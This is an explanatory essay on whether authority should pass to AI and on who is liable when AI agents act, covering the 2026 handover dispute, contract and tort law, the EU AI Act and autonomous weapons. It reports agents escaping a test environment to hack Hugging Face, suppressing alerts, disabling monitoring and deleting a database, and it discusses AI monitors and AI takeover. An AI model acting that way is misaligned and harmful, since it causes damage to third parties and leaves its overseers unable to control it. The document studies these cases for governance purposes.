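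People might also keep their influence after institutions stop needing them. Pensioners do little paid work but are politically powerful in many countries because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire one day. Oil-producing countries give mixed evidence. Several of their governments need little from their citizens and largely ignore them, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one as it grew rich. People may therefore have a better chance of keeping their influence if they secure it while institutions still need them.

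AI could also strengthen ordinary people's influence. A resident with a good AI assistant could understand every planning application in the town and object to the bad ones, which today takes a lawyer and a week of free time. How much this helps would depend on what the developers' assistants can do, and it would not help much if nobody could follow the assistants' arguments. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. People could then still have all their votes without knowing how to use them.

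### Machines as successors

Some founders of AI expected machines to take charge, and one came to welcome it. In a talk in Manchester in about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people. He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He predicted this but did not recommend it.

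Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was more enthusiastic. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would work for people for a while and then go their own way as humanity faded out. Minsky, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, took up the comparison in a 1994 article for *Scientific American*, writing that robots would inherit the earth but that they would be our children. In 1961 he had looked forward to computers as "thinking aids", so at different times he supported machines both as aids and as successors.

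The comparison with children is somewhat persuasive, because most parents expect their children to outlive them and don't regard it as a defeat. But children are people, with lives that matter to them. If machines had no experiences, nobody would be there to enjoy the inheritance. A company that built humanity's successor would also be deciding for every family, while parents decide only for their own.

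A few people still argue that humanity should give way to AI. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) describes Dan Faggella's view that people have a duty to create a superior kind of being and then step aside. Shapiro once believed that AI would succeed humanity but now rejects the idea. He accepts that machines will surpass people at practically everything, but argues that this doesn't give them a right to take over.

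Shapiro also argues that nobody will pay for humanity's replacement, because people put their own survival first. This is less convincing, because investors don't need to want the final result if every step towards it makes money. He considers the possibility that people will delegate a little more each year until machines are in charge, but doubts it will happen.

### The handover dispute of 2026

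The public argument in late 2026 was mostly about a different proposal, in which people remain and AI governs for their benefit. The essayist Scott Alexander distinguished the two ideas in an October essay, "Against Against Handover", which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Successionists think AI should rule the earth even at people's expense. Handoverists put people first but think AI systems with the right aims might look after them better than they would look after themselves. Alexander finds the second view plausible. If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning it shared their aims, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

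The science writer Ruxandra Teslo brought the idea to a wider audience after moving to San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls an employee of a large AI company who told her that he saw no alternative to rule by AI after superintelligence. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to everybody dying. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies, and a larger share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of the view. These figures are rough because her essay draws on conversations.

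Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean once it ruled, and when most of humanity would be asked to agree. She doesn't claim to know that a handover will happen, and notes that building a technology doesn't make people good at predicting its effects.

The dispute soon centred on Anthropic. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that many inside the company thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed sources for this, but also cited public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei had told The New York Times that people would want to turn decisions over to AI where lives or safety were at stake. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if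 they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. As Castro reported, Amodei wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he considered wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He distinguished rule by AI from letting AI complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He supported more such automation, but thought people might need to slow or stop it if it threatened severe job losses or if AI was building its successors without adequate supervision.

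Anthropic's written policy is close to this. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic expects to give AI more autonomy as trust grows, but it considers granting AI irrevocable power over high-stakes matters a much bigger step. It wants to avoid taking that step now and leaves open whether to take it later.

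Not all critics were satisfied. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. The February remark fits his distinction fairly well, since a hospital that lets AI read its scans can reverse that decision. A passage in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is harder to reconcile with the distinction. It suggests that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps using a judgement derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he presented this only as a possibility.

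*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. According to Parekh, co-founder Tom Brown said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". By contrast, *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that Amodei's reply matches his other public statements, and reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed handover. Mowshowitz considers the Axios framing uncharitable because anyone who uses a coding agent already lets it make some decisions.

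Rival executives responded by defending human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said people should not accept one. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they called AI just a tool while building much the same products as everyone else. He was right that the products are similar. OpenAI plans to automate AI research, and Anthropic said that Claude was already writing more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September. An executive can sincerely oppose government by AI while selling agents, but we can't tell from the phrase "human control" where such a company would stop automating.

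### Reasons to give AI authority

The simplest argument for giving AI authority is that it may make better decisions. Suppose an AI system that allocates ambulances saves 200 more lives a year in a large city than the dispatchers do. Anyone who wants to keep the dispatchers in charge has to justify those 200 additional deaths a year. Supporters quoted by Axios make the same argument about driverless cars, and think it will eventually apply to preventing disasters and curing diseases.

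This is a strong reason to delegate, but it doesn't support a permanent transfer. The city can let the system send every ambulance and keep the right to replace it next year. The city would still get nearly all the benefit, and it would be better protected if the system began to neglect the poorer districts.

A better argument for permanence is that people can abuse power. Human control means control by particular people, and a ruler with an army of obedient machines would no longer depend on anyone's consent. Karnofsky worried in 2011 that somebody might use even a tool AI to take over the world. An AI with lasting authority to refuse orders to help could prevent this, but only if whoever was in power could not change its instructions. Countries similarly put some rights in constitutions to stop the government of the day from removing them.

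The comparison with a constitution also shows a weakness in the argument. People can amend a constitution, though slowly and with large majorities, and the judges who interpret it retire and die. Neither limit would apply to a permanent AI ruler. Someone who fears tyrants could instead support AI systems that refuse to help with a coup but have no power to govern, and whose rules a broad majority can change.

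Mowshowitz gives a less hopeful reason to expect a handover. He opposes one, but thinks that not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative he knows of that wouldn't collapse or lead to something worse. If one country's military waits for human approval and another's doesn't, the first may feel forced to stop waiting. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, as saying that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI because those that embrace it succeed. This is Gwern's argument about tools and agents, applied to governments. It may explain why people would give up authority, but it doesn't show that they would be better off.

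### Reasons to keep it

Many people value self-government even when it leads to worse decisions. A country's citizens could reasonably refuse a wiser and richer neighbour's offer to run it well for ever. Colonies made a similar choice when they demanded independence from empires that claimed to govern them better. An adult who makes poor financial choices would resent having a guardian take them over, even if the guardian chose well.

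In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) argues that humanity has no single will for an AI to serve, since even one person has competing desires and a society is far more divided. An AI with final authority would have to settle conflicts over religion, land or how to raise children, and the losing side could never overturn the result. People who lose an election, by contrast, can campaign to win the next one.

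Zhou concludes that perfect alignment is impossible. That may be true, but human governments aren't perfectly aligned with anybody either, so it doesn't show that an AI government would be worse. His claim that nobody should have absolute power is more persuasive. It applies equally to a handful of company directors who command obedient AI, so it supports spreading power widely and not just putting people in control.

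A numerical example can make the case for reversibility. Suppose people must choose between handing over decisions permanently and delegating them in a way they can revoke. The example's values are invented, and higher numbers are better for people.

| | The AI shares people's aims | The AI doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent handover | 100 | −900 |
| Delegation that people can revoke | 90 | 40 |

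With a good AI, delegation is worth slightly less because supervision slows it down. With a bad one, people notice the problem and take back control. If *p* is the probability that the AI shares people's aims, a permanent handover is better only if:

100*p* − 900(1 − *p*) > 90*p* + 40(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 10*p* > 940(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 940/950, or about 99 per cent. Someone who thinks that a bad AI would govern poorly without causing a catastrophe might replace −900 with 0, and *p* would then only need to be above 80 per cent. Someone who valued self-government for its own sake would require a higher probability before delegating, and someone who expected human rulers to misuse the AI would accept a lower one.

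People are unlikely to reach 99 per cent certainty by watching how an AI behaves, because a system with different aims could behave well until it had permanent power. Researchers might one day be able to read a system's aims from its inner workings, which would make the case for a handover much stronger.

But the calculation also assumes that people can take control back. Suppose they would succeed only one time in ten, because they had forgotten how to do the work or didn't notice the problem. Delegation to a bad AI would then be worth 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × (−900) = −806, and the threshold for a permanent handover would fall to about 90 per cent. People lose less by giving up their authority when they are less able to use it. Anyone who opposes a handover therefore has a reason to care about doctors' skills and about whether institutions still need people.

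The companies' plans for keeping control are still vague on this. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

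The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants trustworthy AI systems to monitor other AI systems and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz, who praises Barak's post, points out that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak knows no good way to set one. Barak's plan would also leave people relying on the monitors, whose work they might not be able to check.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has made a more modest proposal that AI companies report to governments how much of the work of building AI they have automated. The reports would let people outside the companies see how far automation had gone while they could still object, but wouldn't stop anyone from giving up control.

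## Who is responsible when software acts

When a program buys, promises or damages something, courts and legislators have mostly treated it as a tool of the person or company behind it. This works well for programs that follow their owners' instructions exactly, but less well for agents that choose their own steps, especially when one company trains the model, a second builds a product on it and a customer gives it a task.

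### Contracts that nobody read

*Spirits in the Material World*, a study of software agents in electronic commerce, lists the difficulties that traditional contract law created for automated trade: only legal persons can make contracts, they need the legal capacity to do so, and both parties must intend to agree. One solution it considers is to treat the software as a legal person.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can make a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. For example, a carmaker's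 computer can order parts and a supplier's computer can confirm the order. The official comments explain that the intention needed for a contract comes from how people program and use the machines.

Under the comments, an electronic agent is "a tool of that person," and whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. Engineers use the word "tool" differently. An engineer would call the carmaker's program an agent because it acts without approval, but the law treats it as a tool because its actions count as the carmaker's.

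A user can be worse off with a tool than with a human assistant. If an assistant buys something the employer never authorised, the employer can sometimes refuse to pay, unless the seller had good reason to think the assistant had permission. If the employer does refuse, the seller can make a claim against the assistant. A program has no authority to exceed and no money, so the user usually has to pay for what it buys.

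The 1999 Act's drafters wrote that electronic agents might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and writing new instructions for themselves. Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of this. The drafters did not say whether such a program would still be a tool. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* treats the Act as applying to today's AI purchasing agents, and the definition is wide enough to cover them.

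A harder problem is whose tool the program is. The comments attribute its messages to "the person operating or programing the machine", and in 1999 one company often did both. With an AI agent, the customer, the company that runs the product and the company that trained the model may each fit part of that description.

Judges also sometimes need to know what somebody was thinking. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had let one firm's software sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the firm's programmer had known, decided that he had not set out to exploit an error, and held that the exchange was wrong to reverse the trades. This approach requires a programmer who had thought about prices, but nobody who trains a language model decides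 what it should pay for a flight.

The United Nations' trade-law commission offered a partial answer in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. Countries can choose to adopt a rule that stops one party from relying on an action by the other party's system if the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. This would help a buyer whose agent offered $48,000 for a $480 ticket, but not one whose agent paid the normal price for the wrong flight.

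### Air Canada's chatbot and California's AB 316

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused a refund.

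In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought the airline was in effect claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare.

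This famous case settled less than people often assume. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, so the ruling did not address who is responsible when software takes an action. The claim was for negligence, and Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence, even if the chatbot still gave one customer a wrong answer.

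California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers found remarkable. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and some developers had tried this defence.

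A rule that bars developers from arguing "the model decided to do it" is simple, but its effect depends on which defenses remain. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, claim that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame somebody else. A developer can therefore argue that "no reasonable developer would have expected the model to do it", which is nearly the same as the barred argument when an agent finds its own way to a goal.

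Whether a developer is liable will depend largely on how precisely a court thinks it had to foresee the harm. Many people could predict that an agent with access to a company's files might use a password it was not supposed to use, but few could predict which password it would find, in which file, and which database it would delete. If courts ask only about the general kind of harm, each incident that becomes public will make it harder for developers to claim they could not have foreseen the next one. A written standard such as Microsoft's draft code may also help courts decide what a careful developer would have done.

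### Electronic persons

Lawmakers could instead make the software itself responsible. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, to consider new rules on liability for robots. According to a press text from the Parliament's legal affairs committee, reproduced in FIAMC's *Robots*, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long term become "electronic persons", to clarify who was responsible for damage. The committee also wanted compulsory insurance for driverless cars and a fund to compensate victims.

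A legal person does not need a mind. Corporations are legal persons, so they can own property, make contracts and pay damages. Philosophers and lawyers have worried about a "responsibility gap", which arises when a machine keeps learning after it is sold and does something that neither its maker nor its owner could have prevented. If the machine were a legal person, an "electronic person" with its own money, it could pay the victim without anybody having to prove that a human was at fault.

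In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do, and that the corporate model did not fit because a corporation always has people to represent and direct it.

A more practical objection to making robots legal persons is that a robot owns only what somebody gives it. Suppose a manufacturer puts €50,000 into a delivery robot's account and the robot causes a cyclist €400,000 of injuries. If only the robot is liable, the cyclist is €350,000 short, and the manufacturer has limited its risk to €50,000. Roman law had a similar arrangement for slaves, who were not legal persons but could trade with a fund their owner allowed them. Creditors could often claim no more than the fund was worth. Compulsory insurance would protect the cyclist better without making the robot a legal person.

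The 2017 resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed electronic personhood. The Parliament itself dropped the idea in October 2020, when it stated in another resolution that AI systems had no legal personality. The EU has instead rewritten its product-liability rules to cover software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply them.

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI from the definition of a person, according to a tracker kept by the law firm Orrick.

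Other bills have stalled. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action on it after 21 April. By June its sponsor, Cody Maynard, was talking about bringing back versions of some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Ohio's bill is still pending, and none of the state's AI bills is likely to pass before the December deadline, according to Trau's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026). In Kentucky, Adrielle Camuel proposed in September to bar people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

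Maynard stated the instrument view plainly in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026): "AI should assist humans, not replace human responsibility." He also told Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. His worry is reasonable, because companies do have a motive to blame their software, as Air Canada's defence showed. But a hammer doesn't choose what to hit, and saying that AI is not a person only removes one possible defendant without settling which of the remaining people should pay.

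Some of the bills also try to settle a scientific question. Ohio's declares that no AI system shall count as conscious. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Legislators who are worried about liability don't need to take a position on this. A corporation is a legal person without being conscious, and a dog is probably conscious without being a legal person. In both cases the law can still say who pays for the damage. (Washington's bill treats AI even more casually. It bans personhood for AI along with weather and atmospheric gases, and its sponsor proposed it after voters in one city had given legal rights to a river.)

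### The person who only approves

European legislators have relied more on putting a person in charge of the system while it runs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot faults, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse a decision, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Act also requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the right training and authority.

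None of these duties applies yet. In spring 2026 EU negotiators reached a political agreement on a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). Under the new dates reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties will start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

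Article 14 is better than a demand for "a human in the loop", because it describes what the human must be able to do. But legislators can require the ability to intervene much more easily than they can require attention. Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people are bad at checking a machine that usually works.

Suppose an official has a 40-hour week to review 1,000 decisions by a benefits system, or 2.4 minutes each. Twenty of the decisions are wrong. The official, tired and with no time to read the files, overturns 50 more or less at random. On average, this corrects one of the 20 mistakes and reverses 49 correct decisions. An inspector who saw that 5 per cent of decisions had been overturned might take it as proof of independent judgement. A better test would be to add some known mistakes without telling the official and count how many the official catches.

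Poor oversight also misplaces blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The official signed all 19 of the mistakes that got through, though the agency set the workload and the supplier built the system.

Courts can look beyond a person's formal approval to how a decision was made. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. It held that calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if a lender relied on it heavily, even though the lender made the final decision on the loan. If courts took a similar approach to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, they would ask what the human overseer actually changed and whether they had a fair chance to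 change it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers, although nobody had told them to. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two main claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a "public nuisance", a danger to the public, by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

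OpenAI developed and ran the agents, so if they were anyone's instruments, they were OpenAI's. But they did something no person at the company had chosen, which makes it harder to see them as instruments. Under the main US law against hacking, prosecutors generally have to prove that somebody acted intentionally or knowingly. If no employee intended the break-in and software can't legally intend anything, there may be nobody to convict of an act that could send a human hacker to prison.

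Bonta's suit avoids this difficulty because it concerns what the company did before the break-in. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents". If a court accepts that figure, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

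OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The company said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The reply may not help much in court, because a risk every lab knows about is foreseeable. But the suit relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If such disclosures mainly give plaintiffs evidence, companies may publish less. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

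*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) rejects the idea that the agents rebelled. It argues that language models extend a plan from within and can't step back to ask whether it still makes sense, so they can't take responsibility for it as people can. Even if future models can question their plans, it would not follow that they should be the ones held liable. Courts hold companies responsible for their employees' actions, even though employees can think for themselves.

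The SAFE AI Act, a proposed federal bill, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer as of 4 December, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

If this means strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, it would change who bears the remaining risk. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, an expected loss of $100,000. A $40,000 safeguard would halve the risk and cut the expected loss by $50,000. A sensible developer would buy it under either strict liability or a negligence rule, because under negligence it would be careless not to. But the agent would still have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing the damage, and strict liability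 would make the developer pay for it instead of the victim.

The law has long made people who keep dangerous wild animals, such as tigers, pay for the harm the animals do, however good the cage was. That seems a fair rule for a developer that tests powerful agents on its own computers. It is harder to justify if a customer ignored the developer's warnings and connected the agent to a hospital's records, so the final text would need to specify who pays in that case.

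### A ticket nobody wanted

These approaches assign responsibility differently even in a small case. Suppose a teacher tells the AI agent in a travel app, "Book my flight to the Portland conference in May, under $500." Her calendar, which the agent can read, lists an address in Portland, Maine. The agent buys a non-refundable $480 ticket to Portland, Oregon, and she notices only after any free cancellation period has ended. The teacher is the user, the travel company is the deployer, and the AI company that trained the model is the developer.

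| Approach | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic-agent rules of 1999 | Probably owes the airline $480 | Repays her if it broke its contract with her or was careless | Usually has no contract with her |
| Electronic person | Claims from the agent's own fund | Probably pays into the fund | May pay into the fund |
| Negligence, as in *Moffatt* | Recovers the money if she relied on the app reasonably | Pays if it did not take reasonable care | Probably pays nothing |
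| AB 316 | Must still prove her case, and may bear part of the loss | Can't blame the agent's autonomy, but can blame the others | The same |
| Laws against AI personhood | Can't sue the agent | No change | No change |
| Article 14 | Gets no protection, as booking travel is not high-risk | No duty | No duty |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably not covered, because she is not a third party | No change | Would pay if the agent had harmed an outsider |

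The 1999 Act protects the teacher less than it would have if she had booked the flight herself. If she had clicked the wrong Portland on an airline's website that gave her no chance to correct the mistake, she could have cancelled by telling the airline promptly and not using the ticket. But that rule covers only errors by individuals, and here her agent made the error. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer when the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. A confirmation screen wouldn't have helped either, because the agent would have clicked through it.

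An electronic person could refund a customer whose booking went wrong if its fund was large enough. If one booking in 2,000 went wrong at an average cost of $480, a charge of 24 cents per booking would cover the losses. But the travel company could collect the same charge and promise refunds itself, without making its software a legal person.

Under AB 316 a court might divide the blame, for example by finding the travel company 70 per cent at fault, the teacher 20 per cent for a vague instruction and the developer 10 per cent. Their shares would then be $336, $96 and $48. The developer's share could rise if it had advertised the model as safe for unsupervised purchases, or fall to zero if it had told its customers to confirm anything non-refundable. In practice, the app's terms of service may matter more than these shares of fault. Few people will go to court over $480.

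The travel company should usually pay, because it let the agent make an irreversible purchase when one question could have prevented the mistake. How it asks also matters. If the screen shows only "PDX, $480, approve?", the teacher may approve without knowing that PDX is the airport in Oregon, so her approval isn't an informed decision. If the screen shows "This flight goes to Oregon, but your calendar says Maine" and she approves it anyway, it is fair for her to bear the cost of the ticket.

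### Weapons that choose their targets

A mistaken killing by an autonomous weapon, unlike a mistaken booking, cannot be put right with money. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. In 2019 the countries that discuss these weapons under a UN arms convention agreed on guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". These governments therefore accepted the instrument view in principle, but they had no detailed rules for applying it.

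After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

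The experts will have to deal with a gap in the law on war crimes like the one in the law on hacking. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon that identified tanks correctly in every test, and it destroys an ambulance. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so perhaps neither the commander nor the programmer has committed one. The commander's country could still owe compensation. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it is wrong to use weapons in war if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

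An autonomous weapon replaces the judgement for which a court could have tried a soldier who deliberately or recklessly fired on an ambulance. One reply is that ordinary missiles also go astray without anybody committing a crime, but a missile that malfunctions has not replaced a soldier's judgement.

Rules could narrow this gap by limiting what a commander may activate. A ship's captain who switches on a defence against incoming missiles for ten minutes, in an empty stretch of sea, knows nearly everything it could hit, so switching it on is close to deciding on each target. A commander who releases a weapon to search a city for a month has made no such decision about the people it finds weeks later.

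Governments could also require a person to approve every strike. They would then have to specify how much time and information that person gets, because an officer with 20 seconds and a blurred picture is not in a much better position than the official with 1,000 files.
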